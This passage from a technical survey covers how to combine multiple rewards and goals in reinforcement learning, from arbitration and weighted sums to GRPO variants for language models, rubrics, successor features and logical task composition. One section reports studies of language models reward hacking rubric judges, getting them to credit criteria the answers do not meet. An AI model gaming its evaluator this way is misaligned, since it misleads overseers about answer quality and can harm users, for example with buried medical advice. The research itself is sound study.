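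Their own arbitrator, GRACIAS, outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_k w_k(s)\, Q_k(s,a)$$

The arbitrator learns the weights from the overall reward, so it can shrink the values of a module whose scale is too large. Fixing the weights to be equal makes this rule the same as plain addition, and putting all the weight on one module makes it the same as Arbi-Q. Over five runs per method, GRACIAS learned good policies in all three environments when the modules' scales were mismatched. An undivided deep Q-network did about as well but took longer.

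Gupta and colleagues chose the mismatched rewards for this test partly because plain addition did badly with them. With matching scales, which make a fairer test, addition learned as well as GRACIAS in the rabbit's world and slightly faster at first. In Qbert, addition did badly even with the best scales they could find. They suggest that the modules' importance changes from state to state in that game, which no fixed set of weights can reflect.

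### Competing bodily needs

When the scales do match, plain addition can work well. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated an animal with four needs, such as food and water. Each need has an internal level that falls slowly and rises when the animal is near the matching resource. The levels start at 0.5, and the animal should raise them to 5 and keep them there. The resources are in different parts of a grid, and the animal sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it and its four levels.

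One agent had a single deep Q-network, while the other had a separate network for each need and added up their Q-values. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters, and every module received the same input as the single network, so the modules had no advantage from a smaller state. The discount factor was 0.5, which worked best for the single network and also makes attractors less likely.

The undivided agent needed a long period of random exploration to do well, while the modular agent did at least as well with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that following one module's values provides exploration for the others. When the agent goes to get water because the water module's values are largest, the food module learns about a part of the grid that its own values would not have led the agent to visit.

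Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one need at a level of 20, which neither agent had seen before. The modular agent kept the other three needs near their targets, while the undivided agent lost control of them and didn't clearly recover. But the two agents also had different rewards, which may explain much of this result. If $d_i$ is the distance of need $i$ from its target, the undivided agent's reward was the reduction in

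$$D = \sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4}$$

while each module's reward was the reduction in its own $d_i^2$. Suppose three needs are on target and one is off by 1. Fixing it earns a reward of 1 under either formula. If another need is stuck at 20, its distance is 15, and the same improvement reduces $D$ only from 225.002 to 225. The undivided agent's reward falls to about 0.002, assuming the stuck need stayed in the formula, whereas the module still gets 1. A single network trained on the sum of the $d_i^2$ terms would have separated the effect of the modules from the effect of the square root.

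This objection applies less to the exploration result, because all four needs started equally far from their targets. When those distances are equal, the two rewards differ only by a constant factor.

### What a weighted sum can't select

Even with agreed scales, a weighted sum can't express every reasonable compromise. Suppose an agent serves two offices and has three options, which fulfil fractions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) of the offices' requests. With positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the options score $w_1$, $w_2$ and $0.4(w_1 + w_2)$. The larger weight is at least half the sum, so one of the first two options always scores higher than the third. An option that served both offices equally could score highest only if it fulfilled more than half of each office's requests.

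Other rules do select the third option. A rule that maximises the minimum picks it because the worst-served office gets 0.4 under that option and nothing under the other two. A rule that maximises the product of the two numbers also picks it.

Whether this limit matters depends on whether the agent can alternate. If it serves each office on half the days, each gets 0.5 on average, which is better than 0.4. The third option is right only if each day counts separately, for instance because an office can't function on a day without deliveries.

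### Several rewards for one language model

The same problems arise in training language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest description, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the reward comes at the end. Developers usually want several things from an answer, so they build the reward from parts. Some parts are reward models, which are networks trained to score a quality such as helpfulness or safety. Others are rule-based checks, such as testing whether a program passes its tests. Others are rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model, called the judge, checks one by one.

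Usually only the reward is split into parts. The model learns a single policy from the combined score, without a value function for each part. This avoids attractors, but the parts still have to be on the same scale.

### Normalising before adding

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them. Answer $j$, with total reward $r_j$, gets the advantage

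$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that adding rewards together before normalising them loses information. Suppose two answers each receive two rewards, and each reward is either 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better answer meets one goal in the first case and both in the second. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then normalises over the whole batch to keep the numbers in a stable range.

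GDPO doesn't recover every difference between answers that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues mention a group of three answers, two of which earn only the first reward and one only the second. Each answer's total reward is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's are zero too, because the two sets of normalised rewards are opposites and cancel.

Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With only the division by the standard deviation removed, the model did much worse because it never learned the format. On mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO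 on all five benchmarks for the smallest model, but results for the two larger models were mixed. GDPO kept more answers within the limit in every case.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found another reason to normalise first. When GRPO normalises a weighted sum, the effective weight on part $k$ is

$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}$$

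where $\lambda_k$ is the weight the designer chose, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that part within the group, and $\sigma_S$ is that of the weighted sum. If one part varies five times as much as another, it gets five times the influence at equal weights. Changing one weight also changes $\sigma_S$, and with it the effective weights of all the other parts.

Normalising each part first makes the training signal independent of the parts' units. But, like the rescaling rule in the office, it makes the comparison between two answers depend on which other answers are in the group. Suppose a safety rule gives an answer 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If 8 of 16 answers break the rule, each violation is one standard deviation above the mean. If only one does, it is 3.9 standard deviations above, so the same violation counts almost four times as much. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge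 that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. Extra weight on rare violations may be welcome, but it is an unstated change to the goal.

### When one part is easier than the others

Normalising doesn't stop a model from concentrating on the easiest part of the reward. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, but reducing it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

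Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better. With two separate rewards, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1. With the conditional reward, the short wrong answer scores 0, the long correct one 1, and a short correct one 2. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a set of hard competition problems:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
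|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version was more accurate than the untrained model. It also lost some control over length, a tradeoff that a designer who puts correctness first would want.

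Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, explain when a part of the reward will suffer. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the change in the average of part $m$ is approximately

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta \,\text{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

where $s$ is the combined score and the covariance is over the answers the model currently gives to a prompt, averaged over prompts. A part improves if answers with a high total also tend to do well on that part. Suppose half of a model's answers are short, clear and wrong, and the other half are long, unclear and right. With equal weights on accuracy, brevity and clarity, the wrong answers score 2 and the right ones 1, so training makes the model less accurate. Nothing about the three goals themselves rules out a short, clear, correct answer, but the model isn't producing any to learn from.

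### Do constraints beat sums?

A designer can set a limit instead of choosing a weight. *LACONIC* (2026) maximises the task reward while limiting the average number of tokens per answer, so hard problems can get longer answers than easy ones. Girgis and colleagues limit how often a behaviour may occur, for example by allowing an agent in a gridworld to drive over lava on at most 1% of runs. Such a limit is easier to choose than a weight because the designer can specify the desired result directly.

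The standard method turns the limit back into a weight that adjusts itself. For a reward with average $J_R$ and a cost with average $J_C$ that should stay below $d$, the agent maximises

$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d)$$

and $\lambda$ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. As *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out, goals with fixed weights and goals with limits then enter the same combined reward. At any given moment, the agent is still maximising a weighted sum.

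So constraints on averages have the same limit as weighted sums. In the example with two offices, suppose the designer wants as much as possible for the first office, with at least 0.3 for the second. The options (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) score $1 - 0.3\lambda$, $0.7\lambda$ and $0.4 + 0.1\lambda$. The first option is best when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the second when it is above 1, while the third is never best. The agent can meet the requirement by serving the first office 70% of the time and the second 30%. The average is then (0.7, 0.3), which gives the first office more than the 0.4 it would get from the third option, but on any given day one of the offices gets nothing.

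Lu and Jiang compared constraints and sums directly by training language models for accuracy, brevity and clarity on mathematics problems. They tested nine existing ways of combining rewards, including a fixed weighted sum and a constraint with an adjustable weight. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine improved brevity and clarity at the expense of accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, the fixed sum again reduced accuracy, but the constraint method and most of the others improved all three.

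Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises a part's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls too low. On the Qwen2.5 model, accuracy still fell from its peak with COVER, but by 0.101 rather than the 0.149 seen with a fixed sum, and final accuracy was 0.435 rather than 0.358.

Girgis and colleagues report that normalising each part before applying the adjustable weights kept agents closer to their limits in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task. In the gridworld, they compared this with normalising the weighted sum, so that result supports normalising the parts first, not the use of constraints in general.

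### Rubrics and how models exploit them

Rubrics take the splitting of a reward further than two or three parts. A medical question may come with thirty criteria, such as "tells the user to call emergency services". If $s_i$ is 1 when the judge decides that an answer meets criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, the usual reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

People can read such a score criterion by criterion, but a model can learn to get the judge to mark criteria as met when they aren't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met but that three stronger models all marked as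 not met.

With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. In about a third of cases, a criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted an answer that included only some of them. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the rest, the answer was about the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

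Even when the strong judge was used in training, models given the rubric rated the trained model's answers above the untrained model's, while models judging overall quality without a rubric did the reverse. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Researchers have proposed several repairs. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in the rubric before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training, in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric varies during training. All three still give higher scores for meeting more criteria.

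### Criteria that have to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding the scores is itself the problem, because meeting easy criteria can make up for missing an important one. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its score on criteria like those used in training (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians (appropriateness) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

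Length alone doesn't explain the drop, since cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged. An experiment that involved no training suggests that the reward is responsible. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item, such as a condition or test, without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase caused.

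The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria. If the model's chances of meeting the criteria are independent, the benefit of raising its chance of meeting one criterion is proportional to its chance of meeting all the others in the group. Suppose three criteria are each worth 0.1. If their scores are simply added, raising the chance of meeting one by ten percentage points always adds 0.01 to the average reward. If the three form a group, the same improvement adds 0.024 when the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but only 0.0003 when it meets each 10% of the time. Padding an answer with isolated easy points therefore adds almost nothing to the reward, but a model that rarely meets any of the criteria gets little guidance about where to begin.

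Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. In the editing test, recommending an unnecessary high-risk medical test lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8 points but changed the additive reward by only 0.3.

With ProRubric, appropriateness reached 36.8 and coverage 35.0, both better than with the additive rubric. But appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so the grouping recovered only part of the loss. Credit still adds up across groups, so a good score in one can offset a failure in another. Sorting the original criteria into groups without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge give the whole list one overall score, without dividing the reward, recovered nearly 40%.

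## Reusing learned values for new goals

The weights on the parts of a reward can change. People in an office might want mail more than coffee one week and the reverse the next. Ordinary Q-values depend on the old weights, so the agent must relearn them, or replan if it has a full world model. Several methods avoid both by storing values in a form that takes a new goal as input.

### Successor features

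Suppose a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(s,a,s')$, called features, describes each step. In the office, one feature could be 1 when the agent picks up coffee and 0 otherwise, and another could do the same for mail. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k\,\phi_k(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

The weights $w$ are the same at every step, so they can come out of the expected return:

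$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t^\top w\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\Bigr]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Each entry of the successor feature vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of one feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barreto, Dabney and colleagues developed the idea from Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts future visits to each state.

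This is the same algebra that lets reward modules add up when they all evaluate one policy. Successor features obey a Bellman equation with $\phi$ in place of the reward, so ordinary value-learning methods can learn them:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\bigr]$$

Given new weights, the agent can work out what an old policy is worth with $d$ multiplications per action and no further experience.

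### Two stored policies and a new goal

Suppose the agent is in a corridor, with coffee three moves to its left and mail one move to its right. It can pick up each item once, and $\gamma = 0.9$. It has learned a coffee policy, with weights (1, 0), and a mail policy, with weights (0, 1). Under each policy, it fetches the corresponding item and then stands still.

| Stored policy | First action | $\psi$ (coffee, mail) | Value if $w = (1, 1)$ | Value if $w = (1, -1)$ |
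|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | left | (0.81, 0) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Coffee | right | (0.66, 1) | 1.66 | −0.34 |
| Mail | left | (0, 0.81) | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Mail | right | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

In the second row, the agent steps right, which happens to pick up the mail, and then follows the coffee policy. It reaches the coffee on its fifth step, so the coffee entry is $0.9^4 = 0.66$.

If both items are worth 1, the largest value in the table is 1.66, so the agent steps right. Once it has the mail, the mail policy is worth 0 and the coffee policy is worth 0.73, so it goes for the coffee. It earns 1.66 in total, the best possible, while the coffee policy alone would have earned 0.81 and the mail policy 1. If mail is instead worth −1, the agent goes left and avoids the mail, although it never trained with a penalty for mail.

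The rule the agent is using is generalised policy improvement:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state, provided the values are exact. If each value may be off by up to $\epsilon$, the resulting policy's value can fall below that of the best stored policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in any state.

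Adding up the values of egocentric modules can create attractors, because each module's values are based on a different policy. Generalised policy improvement instead adds up the features within each policy before comparing policies. With two goals worth 1 each, staying therefore scores 0.9 and going for a goal scores 1, so the agent goes for one.

### What the performance bound depends on

Being no worse than the stored policies isn't much comfort if they are all bad at the new task. Barreto and colleagues therefore also bounded the loss compared with the new task's optimal policy. If $w$ is the new weight vector and the agent has stored optimal policies for the weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, then

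$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Bigr)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest length of a feature vector. The loss is small if the agent has solved a task with similar weights, the features are small, the values are accurate and the agent doesn't look far ahead. The number of stored policies matters only if an extra one is closer to the new task than all the others.

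The bound is very loose. In the corridor, the weights (1, 1) are at distance 1 from both stored tasks, so the bound allows a loss of 20. The agent loses nothing, and the whole task is worth only 1.66. The bound also treats (2, 0) as a distant task, although doubling the reward for coffee leaves the coffee policy optimal. The bound is more useful for deciding which policies to keep. Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only when its task's weights are far enough from those of every stored task.

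Successor features were tested on a continuous map of four rooms, where the agent collected objects of three kinds on its way to a goal. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and set new rewards for the three kinds. Successor features achieved more than twice the average return of an older method that reuses past policies, which achieved roughly twice that of Q-learning. Agents that learned their features from the first 20 tasks reached good performance sooner than an agent with exact features, perhaps because the learned features gave a signal almost everywhere.

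In another test, a simulated two-jointed arm trained on four of 12 possible targets, and its performance on the other eight also improved. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already given the agent information about the untrained tasks.

### When the reward doesn't fit the features

Suppose the office pays 1 for a delivery containing exactly one of coffee and mail, and nothing for neither or both. No weights on the two features can express this. An agent can still look for the weights that fit best, and *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual least-squares formula:

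$$w = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\, r]$$

If the four kinds of delivery are equally common in the data, the formula gives each item a weight of 1/3. The predicted reward is then 1/3 for coffee or mail alone and 2/3 for both, so the agent will bring both and earn nothing. Rewarding the agent only for bringing both items would produce the same weights, so the agent can't tell the two goals apart.

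A third feature that is 1 when both items arrive would fix this, with weights (1, 1, −2) for the first goal and (0, 0, 1) for the second. Barreto and colleagues point out that every reward can be expressed by some set of features, since the reward itself can be a feature. But the agent needs successor features for the third feature, so the designer has to think of that feature before training.

The method can also fail when the reward is perfectly linear. Suppose another feature records visits to location D, several rooms away, and the new task is to go there. The coffee and mail policies never pass D, so that feature's entry is 0 for every action under both policies. All actions therefore tie at 0, and the agent cannot tell which direction to take even though it has the right weights. An agent with a map could plan the route.

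One response, called universal successor features, is to train a single policy on a wide range of weights before any task arrives, with the weights as an input. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as one of the most popular frameworks for zero-shot reinforcement learning. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), exact evaluation is still possible only for rewards that are weighted sums of the features. Forward-backward representations also learn the features, but they need the reward to be roughly linear in those learned features, and *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) argues for an extra adaptation step to find better policies for the task.

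### Combining goals with and, or and not

In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) worked out when an agent can combine learned values using logic, for example to get exactly one of coffee and mail. In their setting, a task is a set of acceptable goal states, and the agent has to stop at one of them. Earlier work had shown that an agent can handle "or" by taking the larger of two ordinary values. Taking the smaller value doesn't work for "and".

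In a corridor with goal A at cell 0, B at cell 4 and C at cell 12, task 1 accepts A or C and task 2 accepts B or C, so only C satisfies both. As in the paper's four-room experiment, each step gives a reward of -0.1, stopping at an acceptable goal gives 2, and there is no discounting. At cells 1, 2 and 3, task 1 is worth 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, because its nearest acceptable goal is A, and task 2 is worth 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9, because its nearest is B. The minimum of the two is 1.7, 1.8 and 1.7, which peaks at cell 2, where there is no goal. An agent that starts between A and B walks to cell 2 and stays there, because staying scores 1.7 and moving either way scores 1.6.

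An ordinary value describes only the goal that is best from the current cell, so near A and B neither value function contains any information about C. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore index the values by goal. $\bar Q(s,g,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then ending at $g$, with a huge penalty for ending at any other goal. The operations become

$$\bar Q_{1 \wedge 2} = \min(\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2), \qquad \bar Q_{1 \vee 2} = \max(\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2), \qquad \bar Q_{\neg 1} = \bar Q_{\mathcal U} + \bar Q_{\varnothing} - \bar Q_1$$

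where $\bar Q_{\mathcal U}$ belongs to the task that accepts every goal and $\bar Q_{\varnothing}$ to the task that accepts none. After combining the values, the agent picks the best goal and heads for it. These are the values at cell 2, if stopping at an unacceptable goal gives −0.1:

| Task | End at A | End at B | End at C | Agent heads for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A or C) | 1.8 | −0.3 | 1.0 | A |
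| 2 (B or C) | −0.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | B |
| 1 and 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.0 | C |
| 1 or 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | A or B |
| not 1 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −1.1 | B |

This works because the best route to a given goal is the same in every task, and only the reward on arrival changes. The tasks must therefore share their states, actions, transition probabilities and possible goals, the moves must be deterministic, and the rewards may differ only at the goals. For the full laws of Boolean algebra to hold, the reward at each goal must also be one of two values. These conditions exclude many combinations of tasks. For example, one task cannot penalize the agent for breaking decorations along the way unless every task has the same penalty.

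### Sixteen tasks from two

Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent on two tasks in a map of four rooms with a goal in the centre of each. One task, T, accepts the two top rooms, and the other, L, accepts the two left rooms. Together they give each room its own label:

| Room | Accepted by T | Accepted by L | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | yes | yes | T and L |
| Top right | yes | no | T and not L |
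| Bottom left | no | yes | L and not T |
| Bottom right | no | no | neither T nor L |

Joining these formulas with "or" can produce any set of rooms. Four rooms have $2^4 = 16$ subsets, counting the empty one, so two base tasks yield 16 tasks. In general, $K$ well-chosen base tasks distinguish $2^K$ goals and yield $2^{2^K}$ tasks. The method also worked in a video game where the agent saw only images. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could, without further training, collect only blue squares or only objects that were either blue or square but not both.

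The base tasks are less important than the count makes them look. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that the composed value for each goal is copied from $\bar Q_{\mathcal U}$ if the task accepts that goal, and from $\bar Q_{\varnothing}$ if it doesn't. This is why each column of the corridor table contains only two different numbers. Negation already requires both functions, so the agent gains nothing by also learning T and L. With 16 goals, the original method needs six value functions, but these two are enough. The agent can apply the logical operations to the sets of goals before it looks up any values.

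Each of those two functions still covers every goal, so the amount to learn grows in proportion to the number of goals. The number of tasks is enormous because there are so many ways to choose which goals count.

In experiments with 4, 8 and 16 rooms' worth of goals, the two-function method reached the optimal policy sooner than the original method. In the video game, the original method needed fewer training steps per value function, but more in total.

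### Random transitions

Goals stop being independent when the agent can't be sure where it will end up. Suppose a lift takes one step and lets the agent out at A or B at random, ending the episode, while walking to either takes ten steps. For the task "A or B", the lift is worth about 1.9 and walking about 1.0. But the values learned for each goal include a huge penalty for coming out at the other. The lift therefore scores below walking under both sets of values, so the composed agent walks.

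Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that in some environments, each of the $2^{|\mathcal G|}-1$ non-empty sets of goals has a different best action. With 16 goals, there are 65,535 such sets, and no small collection of stored policies can cover them.

Ordinary slipping, where a move sometimes goes in the wrong direction, does much less damage. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that composed policies stayed optimal or very close to it under these conditions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof retrained agents in the 16-goal map with slip probabilities from 0 to 0.5. Both methods stayed near the optimum at low probabilities and fell below it at higher ones, the original more sharply. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect that errors build up over a chain of logical operations, especially negation, which combines three imperfect value functions. The difference disappeared in the video game, where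 the formulas were shorter.

### Skill machines

A Boolean task ends when the agent stops at a goal, so it can't represent a sequence such as "get coffee, then go to the office". In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) use a reward machine to specify the order, and use composed values within each of the machine's states.

The agent first learns one skill for each event. Some events are also constraints, and the agent's state records whether any of them has changed since the skill began. Reaching the coffee after breaking a decoration is therefore a different goal from reaching it with the decorations intact, so the agent can avoid things on the way. For a new task, value iteration on the reward machine finds the most valuable transition out of each machine state and the transitions worth nothing. In the coffee task, this gives the formulas "coffee, with no decoration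 broken" in $u_0$ and "office, with no decoration broken" in $u_1$. The agent then composes a skill for each formula and starts the task.

If moves are deterministic and the agent can bring about every transition of the machine from any environment state, this policy is guaranteed to complete the task. It may take longer than necessary, because each skill, like an option in HRM, is optimal only for its own stage.

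In the office, the agent learned 11 skills in 100,000 steps and used them for four tasks. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, deliver coffee while people were in the office, and then patrol the rooms, all without breaking anything. The skill machines performed nearly optimally from the first episode. Q-learning failed at the hardest task, and Q-learning with counterfactual experience also failed to learn it within 400,000 steps. Using the composed skills to guide further Q-learning, which can correct the poor routes, gave the best results.

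Learned skills are imperfect, and their failures compound over a long task. If each stage succeeds 95% of the time, all ten stages of a task succeed only about 60% of the time. Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw this in a game with image input. The agent's average score was close to optimal, but it sometimes failed at the two tasks with the most difficult constraints.

### Formulas as instructions

Sometimes choosing each stage separately makes the task impossible. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, give the example of two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both contain a blue square, one also contains a red square, and the other a green one. The instruction is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". An agent that thinks only about reaching blue picks the right room half the time. (The locking doors also violate the condition behind the skill machine guarantee.)

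LTL2Action instead trains one neural network that takes the whole instruction as input, written in linear temporal logic. After every step, a fixed procedure called progression rewrites the formula to leave only what remains to be done. Once the agent has coffee, for example,

$$\Diamond(\text{coffee} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{office}) \wedge \Box\,\neg\text{decoration} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \Diamond\,\text{office} \wedge \Box\,\neg\text{decoration}$$

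The remaining formula serves as a machine state, so the network needs no memory. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false.

The main tests used a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each in two random places. In the avoidance tasks, the agent had to visit letters in order while avoiding others, and the forbidden letters changed as it went along. Training included up to two such sequences in parallel, each up to three stages deep. Vaezipoor and colleagues then tested the agents on sequences up to six deep, and separately on up to three in parallel. The figures are average total rewards, so 1 means that the agent always succeeded:

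| Agent | As in training | Longer sequences | More sequences in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, progression, pretraining | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Recurrent network, progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Next stage only | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Recurrent network, no progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |

Doubling the depth did not hurt the best agent, whose network follows the formula's tree structure, but adding one parallel sequence did. A score of 0.64 corresponds to a success rate between 64% and 82%, depending on how many of the other episodes ended in a violation rather than running out of time. With nothing to avoid, the same agent scored 0.98 on sequences three times as deep as in training and 0.99 with three times as many in parallel. The agent therefore had trouble when several sets of prohibitions applied at once, not with length by itself.

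### Choosing a route through the automaton

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that can also represent tasks that never end, such as visiting blue and green forever. A search lists the paths through the automaton that satisfy the formula. Each path becomes a sequence of pairs, and each pair specifies what to reach next and what to avoid meanwhile. The agent trains on random sequences of such pairs, starting with short ones. Given a new formula, it estimates the value of every listed sequence from its current state and follows the one with the highest value.

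This lets the agent account for later stages and prohibitions before it commits to a goal. For example, if it may go to green or yellow but must avoid blue, it can choose yellow because the path to green passes close to blue.

Jackermeier and Abate tested 16 complex formulas in three environments, over five training runs. Success rates ranged from 86% to 100% for DeepLTL, from 7% to 100% for LTL2Action, and from 0% to 100% for GCRL-LTL, which composes separate policies for each event. DeepLTL also usually took fewer steps. On one letter task, it averaged 12 steps, compared with 21 for GCRL-LTL and 40 for LTL2Action.

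Formula length again predicts success poorly. DeepLTL always solved a formula with nine different letters. Its worst result came from a formula with five colours, in which the agent had to reach an overlap of green and blue while avoiding yellow and orange, and without touching green before magenta.

Listing every path can take a lot of computation, however. If the agent can do ten errands in any order, there are at least 10! = 3,628,800 paths to compare. A designer would have to prune the list or fix part of the order.

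Another difficulty is that several events can be true at once. With ten events there are 1,024 combinations, and the simple condition "coffee" covers 512 of them. DeepLTL encodes a condition as a set of combinations, which hides how simple the condition is. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) instead gives the network short Boolean formulas, and reports an advantage in a chess-based environment where many events interact. A later paper with the same title (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) adds an attention mechanism that lets the policy take future subgoals into account, and reports better results than existing methods in several environments. *SpecRLBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of generalisation. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses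 environments whose observations don't come as ready-made symbols.

### What has to stay the same

These methods skip most or all of the planning that an agent with a full world model must do for each new reward, and in exchange they hold more fixed:

| Method | Fixed between tasks | What a new task supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features | Transitions, features, stored policies | A weight for each feature |
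| Boolean task algebra | Transitions, possible goals, all rewards before the goal | The set of acceptable goals |
| Skill machines | Transitions, events, constraints | A reward machine |
| LTL2Action and DeepLTL | Events, the range of environments and instructions in training | A formula |

If the office moves to another cell, each stored policy's successor feature for deliveries becomes wrong, but its other successor features remain correct. An agent with goal-indexed values has to learn the route to one new goal. An LTL2Action or DeepLTL agent may not need to learn anything, because it observes the positions of letters and coloured zones, which were random during training. That flexibility comes from the varied training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained networks on random object positions.

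All of these methods have more difficulty with a new kind of event. An agent that has never encountered a tea machine, for example, has no feature, goal or symbol for one. Vaezipoor and colleagues report preliminary success with unseen events when the network receives a description of each event's properties instead of an arbitrary symbol, so that it can reuse what it learned about similar objects.

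## Factored world models

A full world model lets an agent plan for goals that nobody anticipated, but a large environment has too many transition probabilities to estimate one by one. A factored MDP needs far fewer. Its state is a list of variables $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, and the next value of each variable depends only on the action and on a few current variables, called its parents:

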